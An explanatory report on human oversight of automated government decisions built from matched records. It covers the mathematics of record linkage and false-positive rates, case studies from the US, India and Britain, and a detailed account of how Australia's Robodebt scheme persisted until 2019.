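# Human oversight of automated decisions drawn from merged government records

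## What is government data matching, and who is meant to check it?

Data matching means comparing records about people across two or more systems to find where they agree or disagree. Governments use it mostly to check claims. For example, a welfare agency compares its list of claimants with the tax office's wage records, or a pension agency compares its payment list with a register of deaths. A disagreement may point to fraud, an honest mistake, or a clerical error in either record, or there may be no problem. Data matching therefore depends on people to catch false alarms, from the caseworker who opens the file to the judge who hears an appeal.

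In an invented case, Joan Petrie's job as a school cook ends on Friday 28 February. On Monday 3 March she claims unemployment benefit of $310 a week and truthfully tells the benefits agency that she is not working. On 14 March the school pays her final month's wages of $2,400 and reports the payment to the tax office. The law in her country counts wages in the week they are earned, so the payment does not affect her claim. In November she receives a letter demanding $1,240, four weeks of benefit, on the grounds that she failed to declare her earnings in March.

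Neither agency's record is wrong. Five steps lie between the records and the letter:

1. Link the records. A program treats the Joan Petrie on the tax file and the J. Petrie on the benefits file as one person, because the date of birth and identity number agree. The technical name for this is record linkage.
2. Compare them. The tax file shows $2,400 in March; the benefits file shows no earnings in March.
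3. Infer a fact. From the discrepancy the program derives a statement about Joan's life, namely that she worked in March and earned about $600 a week. Its output is a flag: a notice that she may have had money she was not entitled to.
4. Make a determination. The agency officially decides that Joan owes $1,240.
5. Act on it. The agency sends the letter and, if she does not pay, takes the money out of a later benefit. Lawyers call a step of this kind an adverse action.

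Joan's case goes wrong at the third step, where the program treats the date of a payment as the date of the work, but other cases go wrong at the first step. The Congressional Research Service's *Centralizing Access to Data to Prevent Improper Payments* (2026) examines Do Not Pay, a US Treasury service that lets agencies check the people they are about to pay against databases of deaths, debts and barred contractors. The Defense Department reviewed its own Do Not Pay matches and found that most were false positives, meaning flags on payees who had done nothing wrong. In one kind of error, a supplier's taxpayer number matched a dead person's Social Security number.

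### Why governments match records

US agencies have matched records since at least the 1970s. In 1977, the federal welfare department's Project Match compared government payrolls with lists of families on welfare to find federal employees who were drawing benefits improperly (Ortiz, *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act*, 2022). Matching is now done on a far larger scale. Treasury screened over 2.3 billion records through Do Not Pay in fiscal year 2026, up from 641 million the year before, according to its announcement, *Treasury Expands Do Not Pay to 99% of Federal Programs* (2026).

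There is a good case for data matching. An agency that relies only on what claimants tell it will pay some wrong amounts and find out late. Officials call this "pay and chase", and recovering the money can cost more than the original overpayment. Checking records before payment avoids the loss and spares the claimant a debt. An agency that gets wage data straight from the tax office also has less need to ask claimants for payslips, and matching can reveal underpayments as well as overpayments.

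It is less clear how much more data agencies need. The Congressional Research Service counted $765.8 billion of overpayments that US agencies blamed on data problems between fiscal years 2021 and 2024. The agencies attributed about 73% of that to staff not checking data they could already access. This is a stronger argument for using existing databases than for building new ones. Some facts, such as how much of the year a child lives with each parent, are not in any known database. Of the 48 agencies that reported using Do Not Pay in fiscal year 2024, 15 said it was not effective in preventing improper payments for them.

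"Improper payments" is the official measure of the problem in the United States, and it is easy to misread. The latest estimate comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. GAO's *Improper Payments*, published in April 2026, gives a total of about $186 billion for fiscal year 2025. That is $24 billion more than the year before, largely because some programmes that had reported no estimate in 2024 reported one in 2025. The total has four parts:

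| Type | Billions of dollars | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Overpayments | 153.1 | The recipient got more than was due |
| Unknown payments | 14.3 | The agency cannot tell whether the payment was proper |
| Underpayments | 10.0 | The recipient got less than was due |
| Technically improper payments | 8.4 | The recipient was entitled to the money, but the agency broke a rule in paying it |

None of these categories requires anyone to have lied. If a clerk types the wrong rate and Joan gets $20 too much, that is an overpayment. If the agency loses the form that proves her claim, the payment may become "unknown". Fraud requires deliberate deception, and the auditors estimate it separately. GAO's *Nine Ways Congress Can Combat Fraud in the Federal Government*, from September 2026, puts the yearly loss at $233 billion to $521 billion. Even the low end of that range is above the improper-payment total,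 so neither figure can be treated as a share of the other. The improper-payment estimate also leaves out some large programmes, including the main federal cash grant for poor families. Eliminating the errors could save the government only a fraction of the total, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *Federal Improper Payments Total $186 Billion in FY 2025*.

### When a flag decides the case

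Agencies can use a flag to start an inquiry or to settle one. Britain's National Fraud Initiative, which compares payroll, pension and benefit records across public bodies, uses flags only to start inquiries. The Cabinet Office's *National Fraud Initiative Privacy Notice* states that the matching involves no decisions, and that nobody can assume fraud or error until a person has investigated. Under Do Not Pay, too, a match normally does not stop a payment, and the paying agency has to find out what the match means.

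An agency can, however, set the payment system to stop a payment automatically when a match meets set criteria. The Office of Personnel Management, which pays federal pensions, does this when the match with a death record is "conclusive". The flag alone then determines whether that payment is made, and any official who looks into the case does so afterwards. This may be sensible with death records, because most of the people affected really are dead and a living pensioner will complain. It is harder to defend when the record is a wage figure that needs interpreting.

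Many arrangements fall in between, and a useful test is what happens to the claimant if nobody does anything. Suppose Joan's first letter had only asked her to explain the $2,400 within 28 days, after which the debt would stand. Formally, the flag has started an inquiry. But if Joan has moved and the letter goes to her old address, the agency takes her silence for agreement, so the flag has decided the case.

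Even a genuine inquiry can harm the person being investigated, according to guidance from the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the country's privacy regulator. Its *Guidelines on data matching in Australian government administration* (2014) count opening an investigation as "administrative action" if it might lead to a penalty or a cut in benefit, and they advise agencies to tell the person first.

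### Fixed rules, risk scores and AI agents

Software can do some or all of the work between the records and the letter. *Automated decision making* (2025), a guide from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts Australia's federal laws, gives examples ranging from finding facts by data matching, to making preliminary assessments and recommendations, to making the decision itself. What the software does matters at least as much as how it works, but three designs come up often.

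A fixed rule is an instruction written in advance, such as "if tax records show wages for a month in which the claimant declared none, raise a debt." Anyone who can read the rule can predict how it will affect Joan and object to it. A statistical risk score is an estimate of how likely a claim is to be wrong, usually from a model fitted to past cases. Officials investigate claims that score above a threshold they choose. The score can show that Joan resembles people who were overpaid before, but not what she did in March.

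An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of steps towards a goal. Given Joan's claim, it might search the tax file, find the payment, look for the school's payroll record, and then draft a letter or file the debt itself. It might well find the date of her last shift, which the fixed rule does not check. It might also go wrong at a step that nobody planned and so nobody thought to review.

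Australia's Robodebt scheme, the best-known failure of government data matching, used fixed rules rather than machine learning to raise debts against welfare recipients from tax data. The later public inquiry described "a system of business rules" that it found "extremely rigid", as iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* records. Automated decisions are older than AI, as the Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* notes, and an agency cannot avoid their risks just by avoiding AI.

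### The people who are meant to check

Nine groups of people may have a chance to stop or undo the letter to Joan. They get involved at different stages and see different information.

| Who checks | When | What they can see |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers and approving officials | Before the first match | The legal authority, the data and the rules, but no individual cases |
| Caseworker | Between the flag and the determination | One person's file, and whatever an employer or bank supplies |
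| The person affected | On getting notice, ideally before any adverse action | Her own history, but seldom the rule behind the flag |
| Tribunal or other appeal body | After the determination, if she appeals | The evidence and the law in one case |
| Ombudsman (an official who investigates complaints against public bodies) | Usually once complaints come in | Many people's complaints, and the agency's documents |
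| Auditor | At intervals, mostly afterwards | Accounts, controls and samples of cases |
| Privacy regulator | Before the start, if the agency gives notice, and on later review | What data moves where, and under what safeguards |
| Court | When somebody sues | Whether the agency acted lawfully |
| Legislature | When it passes laws and budgets, and in later inquiries | Agency reports and the testimony of officials |

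The third step, the inference, is the weakest. The approving officials review the rule without seeing the people it is applied to. Joan knows when she stopped work but not how the agency arrived at $600 a week. The caseworker is the first person who can check the rule against the facts of a case, and only with enough time and a file that shows how the program reached its result.

Approval in advance is the most powerful check, because one refusal protects everyone whose records would have been matched. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Data Integration and Individual Rights* (2022) explains that US federal agencies generally need a written agreement to match records when checking benefit claims, and that a board of senior officials in each agency must approve it. The OAIC's voluntary guidelines ask Australian agencies to publish a description of each programme before it starts,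 send the regulator a copy, and evaluate the programme at least every three years. But approvers work from descriptions, so they would probably miss the problem with the rule that caught Joan unless somebody asked what the date on a wage record means.

A caseworker could settle the matter with one call to the school, but calls cost money. The Congressional Research Service points out that the cost of staff time and recovery can exceed the overpayment. The volume of payments is also a problem. Certifying officers, who are legally responsible for federal payments, once reviewed every invoice they authorised. The auditors now consider that "virtually impossible". Oversight has mostly moved from individual payments to the controls on the systems that process them, so the person who signs may not have looked at the case.

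Joan can supply the missing fact, but only if the letter states the agency's conclusion and gives her time to answer. The Australian guidelines suggest a period such as 14 days, and the US matching statute generally gives 30. If she misses the deadline or the agency does not believe her, she can appeal. A tribunal may then cancel her debt without stopping the agency from applying the same rule to everyone else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) wanted agencies to have a system for identifying tribunal cases that raise significant legal issues, and the tribunal's successor to publish its important first-instance rulings on social security.

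An ombudsman is better placed to notice that a thousand people have received the same letter, but has to get the explanation from the agency that sent it. The Royal Commission recommended giving departments a statutory duty to help with the ombudsman's investigations, and giving the ombudsman a stronger power to obtain information. It also proposed that a new or existing body audit automated decision-making, including its technical side.

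Legislatures can change the law for everyone, but they tend to rely on what agencies send them. The US Congress receives copies of matching agreements and advance notice of new programmes. The White House budget office also had to give Congress a general report on matching until that duty effectively ended in 2000. Ortiz lists an accurate count of matching programmes among the things Congress might still want to develop.

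## How do accurate records produce false conclusions about people?

The tax office and the benefits agency both held correct records of Joan Petrie, but she still received a bill for money she did not owe. A program can draw a false conclusion from accurate records in four main ways. It can join the records of two different people, or spread a yearly total over the wrong weeks. It can rely on a field that is out of date or was collected for another purpose. Or it can look for something so rare that most of its flags are false alarms.

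### Linking the wrong people

Linking records is easy when both files hold the same reliable identity number. When they don't, the program has to compare names, birth dates and addresses. *A Theory for Record Linkage* (Fellegi and Sunter, 1969) set out the mathematics of the standard method. It also pointed out that two different people can have identical records even if nobody has made a mistake, because the records contain too few details to tell them apart.

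The method needs two probabilities for each field:

- m is the probability that the field agrees on two records of the same person. It measures how reliable the field is. Misspellings and house moves pull it below 1.
- u is the probability that the field agrees on two records of different people. It measures coincidence. For sex it is about 0.5.

For each field, the program adds log2(m/u) to the pair's score if the records agree and log2((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative, if they disagree. The total is the match weight, and each extra point doubles the odds that the two records belong to one person.

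Suppose Joan's tax record had no identity number and the program had to judge the pair below. The values of m and u come from *Probabilistic Linking*, an Australian government guide.

| Field | Benefits file | Tax file | m | u | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Joan Petrie | Joan Petrie | 0.95 | 0.01 | +6.57 |
| Date of birth | 4 May 1979 | 4 May 1979 | 0.90 | 0.01 | +6.49 |
| Sex | F | F | 0.95 | 0.50 | +0.93 |
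| Address | 12 Mill Lane | 80 Station Road | 0.70 | 0.01 | −1.72 |
| Match weight | | | | | +12.27 |

A weight of 12.27 means that this pattern is about 4,900 times as likely if the records belong to one woman as if they belong to two. The weight does not account for how many other women the program might have picked, so Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, the manual for a linkage program from Britain's Ministry of Justice, adds a term for the chance that two records drawn at random belong to the same person. If both files cover the same million people, that chance is one in a million and the term is −19.93. The total falls to −7.66, a probability of about 0.5%. On these figures the two Joans are almost certainly different people.

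The guide uses round numbers for teaching, which make coincidences look too common. Splink's manual puts u, the chance that two different people share a date of birth, nearer to 0.0001. With that value, if one pair of strangers in 100 shares the name, the probability that records matching on name and date of birth belong to the same person rises to about one in three. If only one pair in 10,000 shares the name, the probability is 98%. The same match can therefore be near-proof for a person with a rare name but weak evidence for a person with a common one.

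Somebody also has to decide what weight counts as a link. Under Fellegi and Sunter's rule, the program links pairs above an upper cut-off, rejects pairs below a lower one, and leaves those in between for a person to examine. Because that work is expensive, the rule keeps the middle group as small as the chosen error levels allow. An agency that tolerates more errors can use a single cut-off, and then nobody examines the doubtful pairs.

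Adding up the weights is valid only if the fields are independent, meaning that two strangers who share a name are no more likely than other strangers to share a date of birth. In fact they are more likely to, because names go in and out of fashion, and a woman called June was probably born in June. Goel, Meredith and colleagues (2020) measured the effect in *One Person, One Vote*, which estimates how many Americans voted twice in the 2012 presidential election. An earlier method that ignored changing fashions in names gave about 200,000 double votes on their data, while their own gave about 22,000.

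### The Crosscheck voter lists

Goel and colleagues also tested a real matching programme, Crosscheck, in which a consortium of US states compared their voter rolls and flagged any two registrations with the same first name, last name and date of birth. In 2012 it handled more than 45 million records and flagged more than a million. They obtained the 100,140 pairs that Crosscheck had sent to Iowa. For 34,900 of these, both states had recorded the last four digits of the voter's Social Security number, which two strangers have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of sharing. The researchers could then see how many flags were right and how the people flagged had voted.

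| Votes cast in 2012 | Same four digits (one person) | Different digits (two people) |
|---|---|---|
| On both registrations | 7 | 1,476 |
| Only on the earlier registration | 2,542 | 1,678 |
| Only on the later one, or date unknown | 9,430 | 2,581 |
| On neither | 14,008 | 3,178 |
| Total pairs | 25,987 | 8,913 |

Crosscheck was fairly good at finding people with two registrations. In about three-quarters of the pairs it flagged, both registrations belonged to the same person. But people can end up with two registrations by moving house, which is not fraud. Crosscheck was nearly useless for finding double voters. Of the 1,483 pairs in which a vote was recorded under both registrations, only seven were two registrations of the same person.

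Acting on the flags could block legitimate votes. An Indiana law required registrars to cancel the Indiana registration if the one in the other state was newer. Among the pairs that did belong to one person, the older registration was the one in use in 2,542 cases, so a rule of this kind could block more than 300 legitimate votes for every double vote it prevented. The law also relied on name and birth date alone. Based on the Iowa figures, such a rule would have affected another 3,154 votes by people who shared those details with a stranger.

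The data come only from Iowa, and the pairs with known digits are not a random sample of all pairs. To allow for this, the researchers assumed double voting was five to ten times as common as they had estimated, and the rule still blocked far more legitimate votes than double votes.

### Samagra Vedika and the food cards

In the Indian state of Telangana, a family could lose its subsidised rice if software linked the wrong records. The state's system, Samagra Vedika, bought from the company Posidex, searches as many as 30 government databases to build a profile of each resident. Names and addresses vary widely between these databases. Amnesty International (2024) concluded from the state's presentation to the World Bank that the software appears to link records by name, address, date of birth, phone number and father's name.

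In Telangana, a family that owns a car cannot have a food card. The Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024) describes the case of Bismillah Bee, whose husband, Syed Ali, pulled a rickshaw. The vehicle register may have been correct in every detail, but the software linked Syed Ali to a car that belonged to another man, Syed Hyder Ali.

Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards between 2014 and 2019. In *S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana* (2022), the Supreme Court of India considered a complaint that the cardholders had not been given a hearing, and ordered the state to verify all the cancelled cards in the field. The state received 491,899 applications for verification. By July 2022 it had processed 205,734 of them and approved 15,471, or 7.5%.

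The Pulitzer Center reads this as a sign that at least 7.5% of the cancellations were wrong. That is plausible, but the figure is not an error rate for the software, because the cancellations began two years before the state introduced it and some families may have become eligible after their cancellation. The figure could also be too low, because only about a quarter of the families applied and the count would leave out eligible people who had given up. The state said it attached a vehicle or house to the wrong person in fewer than 5% of cases and had corrected most of those errors. It also argued that the old system of home visits had led to corruption.

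Outsiders cannot settle the matter because the state refused to release the source code, saying the company had rights over it. Amnesty International spent a year trying to audit Posidex's general-purpose linking product instead, but could not afford access. Amnesty is also concerned about the cut-off for treating two records as a match. A low cut-off catches more real car owners, but also wrongly identifies more people as owners, as happened to Syed Ali. A government that has paid for a system to find fraud has a reason to prefer a low cut-off.

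### Averaging income over a year

Leo Marsh, another invented claimant, works for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year and earns $26,000. He then loses his job and spends the other 13 fortnights on a benefit of $600 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar a claimant earns above $150 in a fortnight. Leo earns nothing while he is claiming, so he is due the full $600 each time.

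The tax office's figure is a total for the year. If the benefits agency divides $26,000 by 26, it gets an income of $1,000 a fortnight, and the rest follows:

- Overpayment in each benefit fortnight: ($1,000 − $150) × 0.50 = $425
- Debt for 13 fortnights: 13 × $425 = $5,525

Every number that went into the sum was correct. Leo owes nothing, and the agency wants back 71% of what it paid him.

Averaging gives the right answer when income is the same every fortnight. When income varies, it can give the wrong answer, for instance when the person claimed for only part of the year and the average includes wages earned outside that period, as it did with Leo.

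The other reason is that the benefit does not fall at a constant rate as income rises, which affects even people who claim all year. Suppose Leo had claimed all year, reported his wages of $2,000 a fortnight, and correctly received nothing while he was working. He would have received $7,800 in total. The program would use his average income of $1,000, which entitles him to $175 in each of 26 fortnights, or $4,550, so it would still calculate a false debt of $3,250. The error can also favor the claimant. A woman who earns nothing one fortnight and $300 the next should lose $75 every second fortnight, but her average is $150 and the program would take nothing.

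For someone on benefit all year, averaging is certain to give the right total only if their income stays every fortnight within a single range where one linear formula sets the benefit. The ranges here are below $150, between $150 and $1,350 (where the benefit reaches zero), and above $1,350.

Australia's Robodebt scheme raised debts by averaging people's incomes, which assumed that those incomes were steady. The government later gave the Royal Commission data on people who had received the main benefits involved between 2010–11 and 2018–19, and an expert who wrote a report on the data summarised them in The Conversation. Among recipients with earnings, income was stable over the financial year for fewer than 3% of those on youth payments, about 5% of unemployed people and adult students, and 5% to 10% of parents. The assumption was therefore false for at least nine in ten recipients with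 earnings. More than 80% of those with variable incomes had periods in which their income was over $200 a fortnight above or below their own average.

### Old fields and borrowed fields

A record can be accurate when a clerk enters it but out of date by the time a program uses it. An address becomes wrong when the person moves, and a citizenship field becomes wrong when the person naturalises. Evidence that somebody has moved can also be wrong. In *The Racial Burden of Voter List Maintenance Errors*, Morse, Huber and colleagues (2021) studied people whom Wisconsin had identified as probable movers and who had not answered a postcard about it. At least 4% of them voted at the address where they were registered, and minority voters were twice as likely as white voters to do so. The true error rate was probably higher, because this figure doesn't count people who hadn't moved and didn't vote.

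Other fields are up to date but mean something different from what the new user expects. Crosscheck's rule treated the registration with the earlier date as the abandoned one. Some states record the date a voter first registered and others record the date of the last change, so a voter who moved away and came back could have the older date on the registration she was using.

In a larger case in Britain in 2025, HMRC, the tax authority, looked for parents who had moved abroad but were still drawing Child Benefit. It used the passenger details that airlines send to the Home office, the interior ministry, before each international flight. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 people as it opened its enquiries. By April 2026, HMRC had confirmed 59% of them as eligible and 38% as ineligible, and the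 remaining cases were still open.

The travel data were poor evidence of where anyone lived. They recorded an intention to fly, so a mother who cancelled her holiday at the last minute appeared to have left the country. They covered only flights, so a family that flew out and took the ferry home appeared not to have come back. So did residents of Northern Ireland who returned through Ireland and across the land border. HMRC knew about such limits from the start. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff had first checked payroll records that HMRC already held for signs that the claimant was still working in Britain.

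HMRC dropped that first check from the full rollout because it had only temporary staff available and thought the check too complicated for them. The period covered by the travel data also grew from one year to five, which nobody had planned. When HMRC brought back a simpler payroll check in the autumn, it restored 5,327 payments automatically. HMRC's own records could therefore have cleared more than a fifth of the people it had suspended.

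The pilot did better, as 54% of the matches it investigated proved ineligible. The auditors warn that the two stages are hard to compare, mainly because HMRC had changed the payroll check. HMRC attributes the difference to its later decision to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone, which probably lowered the standard of proof. The 38% may also be too high, because HMRC stopped paying people who never replied, and some of them may have been eligible. Still, the exercise found real overpayments, and HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million.

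### When the thing sought is rare

Even a good test produces mostly false flags when what it looks for is very rare. If 10,000 of 10 million claimants (0.1%) are ineligible, a test that flags 90% of the ineligible and 0.5% of the eligible will flag 9,000 ineligible claimants and 49,950 eligible ones.

- Correct flags: 10,000 × 0.90 = 9,000
- False flags: 9,990,000 × 0.005 = 49,950
- Precision: 9,000 ÷ 58,950 = about 15%

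About 85% of the people flagged have done nothing wrong. Yet a supplier could truthfully advertise the test as 99.5% accurate, because it gives the right answer for that share of the population. Almost all of those right answers are for eligible people whom the test correctly did not flag.

The precision depends heavily on the base rate. The table applies the same test to populations with more ineligible people in them.

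| Ineligible claimants | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9,000 | 49,950 | 15% |
| 1% | 90,000 | 49,500 | 65% |
| 5% | 450,000 | 47,500 | 90% |

When ineligible people are rare, catching more of them hardly improves precision. A test that flagged every ineligible person would raise the precision in the first row to only 17%. To make even half of the flags in that row correct, the agency would have to cut the false positive rate from 0.5% to about 0.09%.

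HMRC's pilot, which began with a random sample of 200,000 claimants, is a real example of the same arithmetic. The National Audit Office's percentages imply that the travel data picked out roughly 2,200 people whom HMRC then found ineligible, and roughly 1,900 who were eligible. The data wrongly picked out only about 1% of the eligible claimants, but nearly half the matches were wrong because the ineligible people it found were also only about 1% of the sample.

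When an offence is very rare, even a low rate of clerical error can produce more false cases than real ones. Goel and colleagues estimate that about one in 4,000 votes in 2012 was a double vote if every record of who voted was correct. But a poll worker can mark the wrong line in a poll book. They checked paper poll books in Philadelphia against the electronic file and found that 1% of registrations with no vote in the book had one in the file. If that rate held nationally, the estimate would fall to one in 13,000. A national rate of 1.3% would explain nearly all the apparent double voting.

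### How errors compound

A conclusion may depend on several fields all being correct. If three independent fields are each correct 95% of the time, all three are correct about 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). With ten such fields, all ten are correct about 60% of the time. An agency that adds more databases to its profiles may therefore have fewer profiles that are entirely correct, even if each new database is as accurate as the old ones.

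How the agency combines the fields affects how many eligible families it wrongly excludes. In Telangana, a family could lose its card by failing any one of several tests, such as whether it owned a car, had a regular job or ran a shop. If four independent tests each wrongly fail 1% of eligible families, together they exclude about 4%. Requiring a family to fail two tests would exclude far fewer eligible families, but it would also miss some ineligible ones.

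Real errors are often not independent. When a program links Joan Petrie to a stranger with the same name, it brings in the stranger's wages, address and bank account together. Because errors cluster in this way, more of the other profiles are entirely correct than multiplying the accuracy rates of individual entries would suggest. But Joan's profile now has several wrong entries that agree with one another, so a caseworker who looks for a second source to confirm the first will find one.

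### What the merged record leaves out

A caseworker who opened the profile of Bismillah Bee's household would have found an entry for a car, which is nothing unusual. To doubt the entry, the caseworker would need to know that it depended on a similar name, how high the match weight was, and whether another Syed Ali had scored nearly as well. The program has to calculate match weights to link the records, but a caseworker can't recover them from a profile that contains only the result.

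Sometimes the files lack the information needed to tell whether two records belong to the same person. In 65% of the Iowa pairs, at least one of the two states had no Social Security digits for the voter. However long an election official studied such a pair, they would still have had only a matching name and birthday. An official also cannot tell from a single flag how many of the others were false. The same test produced 9,000 correct flags and 49,950 false ones, and the official cannot tell from the flag alone which group it belongs to.

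The caseworker cannot work out Leo's working pattern from the average. A man who earned $1,000 every fortnight would have the same yearly total, and so would one who earned it all in December. To find out what Leo earned in each of the 26 fortnights, the caseworker needs payslips or a call to the employer.

A person who makes the decision still lacks any fact missing from the matched records. HMRC told the auditors that its staff, not an automated system, had made each decision to suspend a payment. Those staff still suspended payments to thousands of eligible parents. Information from outside the travel match (payroll records, documents or a telephone call) cleared those parents.

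Bismillah Bee had to get the car's registration number and trace its real owner herself, with help from a charity. The officials agreed that the algorithm had made an error. They then refused her the card anyway, saying her family's income was too high. According to the Pulitzer Center, it was not.

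## Why did Australia's Robodebt scheme run until 2019?

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which calculated welfare debts by averaging people's incomes, ran from July 2015 to November 2019. In the Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) wrote that the Commonwealth had claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people without a lawful basis.

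The flaw was easy to find. Government lawyers pointed it out before the scheme began, and newspapers were reporting it widely by January 2017. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, spent almost a year finding out why the scheme continued anyway. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) records that the commission obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses.

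The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits and collected debts, designed Robodebt. The Department of Social Services was responsible for the welfare legislation and had the lawyers who knew it best.

### What caseworkers did before 2015

Human Services had been comparing its records with the tax office's for years. The Commission's overview, reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), explains that the department used to pick the roughly 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file and contacted the person. If that did not explain the difference, the officer required the employer to give details of what it had paid. The department could raise a debt only after these checks.

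Officers rarely averaged a person's income, and when they did, the person had usually agreed to it. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, the Commission considered averaging legitimate where other evidence showed that the income had been regular.

In 2015 Human Services proposed to review 866,857 discrepancies from three past tax years. At 20,000 files a year, the review would have taken 43 years. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week, fast enough to finish in ten months. Staff could not phone employers at that pace. The government expected the budget package to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly from this measure, and the forecast depended on taking staff out of the process.

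The forecast also overestimated how much debt was left to find. Officials assumed that hundreds of thousands of discrepancies meant as many debts. But caseworkers had already reviewed the most promising files for each of those years and had probably recovered most of the money.

### The four versions of the scheme

Services Australia, the agency that replaced Human Services, lists four versions of the scheme after the first pilots. All of them used averaging.

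| Version | Start | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|
| PAYG Manual Compliance Intervention | July 2015 | Staff ran the reviews, and averaged the tax data if the person did not answer |
| Online Compliance Intervention | July 2016 for about 1,000 people, September 2016 in full | Recipients answered online, and the program calculated and raised most debts |
| Employment Income Confirmation | February 2017 | A staff member had to take a manual step before the system averaged anyone's income |
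| Check and Update Past Income | October 2018 | Recipients used a new online platform, with staff available by telephone |

Human Services launched the online system without properly evaluating the pilot or the manual version. The software sometimes deleted income that people had already declared. It counted earnings twice when it treated two versions of an employer's name as different employers. People had trouble uploading documents, and the department's own compliance officers also struggled with the system.

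After an outcry over the first debt notices, the department suspended averaging from February to August 2017 for people who had received a letter but not finished their review. It also had to drop its assumption that nearly everyone would manage online, and in 2018 it brought in labour-hire workers to answer the telephones. Even so, between 52% and 66% of the debts it raised from mid-2017 relied on averaging.

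### How recipients came to carry the burden of proof

Under the old system, the department had to find evidence of an overpayment. Under Robodebt, it sent people a figure for their gross income, with the dates the employer had given, and told them to confirm or correct it. If they did not reply, the program averaged the figure, raised a debt and could add a 10% penalty.

People who replied could also be billed on the basis of averaged income. Leo Marsh, the invented claimant who earned $26,000 in the first half of the year, could have correctly confirmed the $26,000 shown in the letter. If his employer had given the whole tax year as the period of employment, the program would then have averaged that amount over the year and sent him a bill. Nobody warned people that this would happen, and the debt notices did not explain the calculation.

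To correct the figure, people needed payslips that could be five years old, but the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed, others were unhelpful, and some people did not want a former boss to know they had been on benefits. Officials had also left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

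Many people never saw the letter, because the department had sent it to an old address or to an online account they no longer checked. Officials could have predicted this from the 2015 pilots, in which about 60% of the 2,600 people covered did not respond. Staff drafted a brief on the results for the department's secretary, its most senior official, but never sent it. By 27 January 2017, the online system had produced debts based on averaged income for 99,404 people, or 76% of those it had dealt with.

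The department said it used averaging only as a "last resort", when people had not supplied anything better. This defence has some merit, because an agency can't let people keep an overpayment just because they ignore its letters. But failing to reply isn't evidence that a person's income was steady, and the department could still have asked the employer. The department also argued that it had relied on the best evidence available. The Commission answered that the best available evidence is no use unless it can support the decision.

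### Early legal advice and the budget process

The law set benefits according to what a person actually earned or received each fortnight. In late 2014, lawyers at Social Services advised that a debt based on averaging "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". Human Services officials thought one section of the Social Security Act allowed averaging, but that section covered only specific circumstances. The department had also compared averaged debts with debts worked out by hand, and just over 95% of the averaged debts were different.

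In January 2015 a Social Services official again advised strongly against the plan. Human Services responded by removing the words "smoothing" and "averaging" from a draft brief to ministers. Scott Morrison, then the Social Services minister, signed the final version on 20 February. That version included Social Services' view that new legislation was necessary, but a reader could easily have missed that averaging was the reason.

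Eleven days later, Human Services had a budget proposal ready that said no legislation was needed. By the time it reached the Cabinet committee on spending on 25 March, the proposal also falsely stated that the way officials assessed income and calculated overpayments would not change. Legislation to allow averaging would have changed the basis on which people had received benefits years earlier, and the Commission thought it would certainly have met opposition.

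The budget process failed because ministers relied on a summary written by the people who wanted the measure approved. The Commission concluded that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had set out to mislead Cabinet, and that the department's secretary had known the proposal was misleading and said nothing. She told the inquiry that her silence was an oversight. The Commission also found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he knew the earlier advice and did not ask why it had apparently changed.

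### The tax office and the privacy regulator

The tax office supplied the data but did not control how Human Services used it. In July 2017 a senior tax official asked Human Services for an assurance about how it was using the data, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. By then the online system had been running at full scale for ten months. Data61, part of Australia's national science agency, had studied the accuracy of the tax data earlier that year, but its results were of limited use because the data it received contained an error. Even a better study would not have exposed the main problem, the averaging.

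The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme also named the OAIC, the privacy regulator, among the bodies that had done nothing to hinder the scheme. A privacy regulator mainly asks whether agencies may share data and whether they protect it, which would not necessarily lead it to ask whether a yearly total can prove a fortnightly debt. It might have asked whether the documents describing the programme matched what the departments were doing, since the Commission later wanted those documents reviewed. But none of the Commission's recommendations is about the regulator itself.

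### The Ombudsman's 2017 inquiry

The Commonwealth Ombudsman began investigating in early 2017 and asked, among other things, whether the scheme was lawful. His staff met officials from both departments on 16 January. The officials from Social Services knew about the 2014 advice but did not mention it. Two days later, one of them asked a lawyer who had worked on that advice for a new opinion. The new opinion was that Human Services could use averaging as a last resort, but it cited no statute or court case in support.

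In February the Ombudsman's office asked Social Services for the scheme's legal basis. According to the Attorney-General's Department's summary, the Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary, decided to hold back the 2014 advice. But Human Services had separately given the Ombudsman the brief that Morrison signed, which referred to a change in the law, so the Ombudsman's staff asked again. On 1 March Social Services sent both pieces of advice. It explained the contradiction by saying that Human Services had since changed its process to let people correct the tax data, but the plan had always allowed that.

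The Ombudsman had the 2014 advice for about a month before he reported in April, so deception does not entirely explain his findings. He gave a lot of weight to a letter from the secretary of Social Services, who assured him that the system was lawful without having checked. Human Services officials also had a good deal of input into the report. The report criticised many technical faults but concluded that the scheme's rules correctly reflected the law. For the next two years, ministers and officials used it as proof that Robodebt was lawful.

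Much the same thing happened in 2019, under a new secretary at Human Services. The Ombudsman drafted a follow-up report with a section on legality. On 8 March the secretary wrote to him that the legal position was "not uncertain", and he took the section out. On 27 March government solicitors gave her draft advice to the contrary. The Ombudsman sent her his final report two days later, and she did not correct what she had told him.

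### The tribunal rulings

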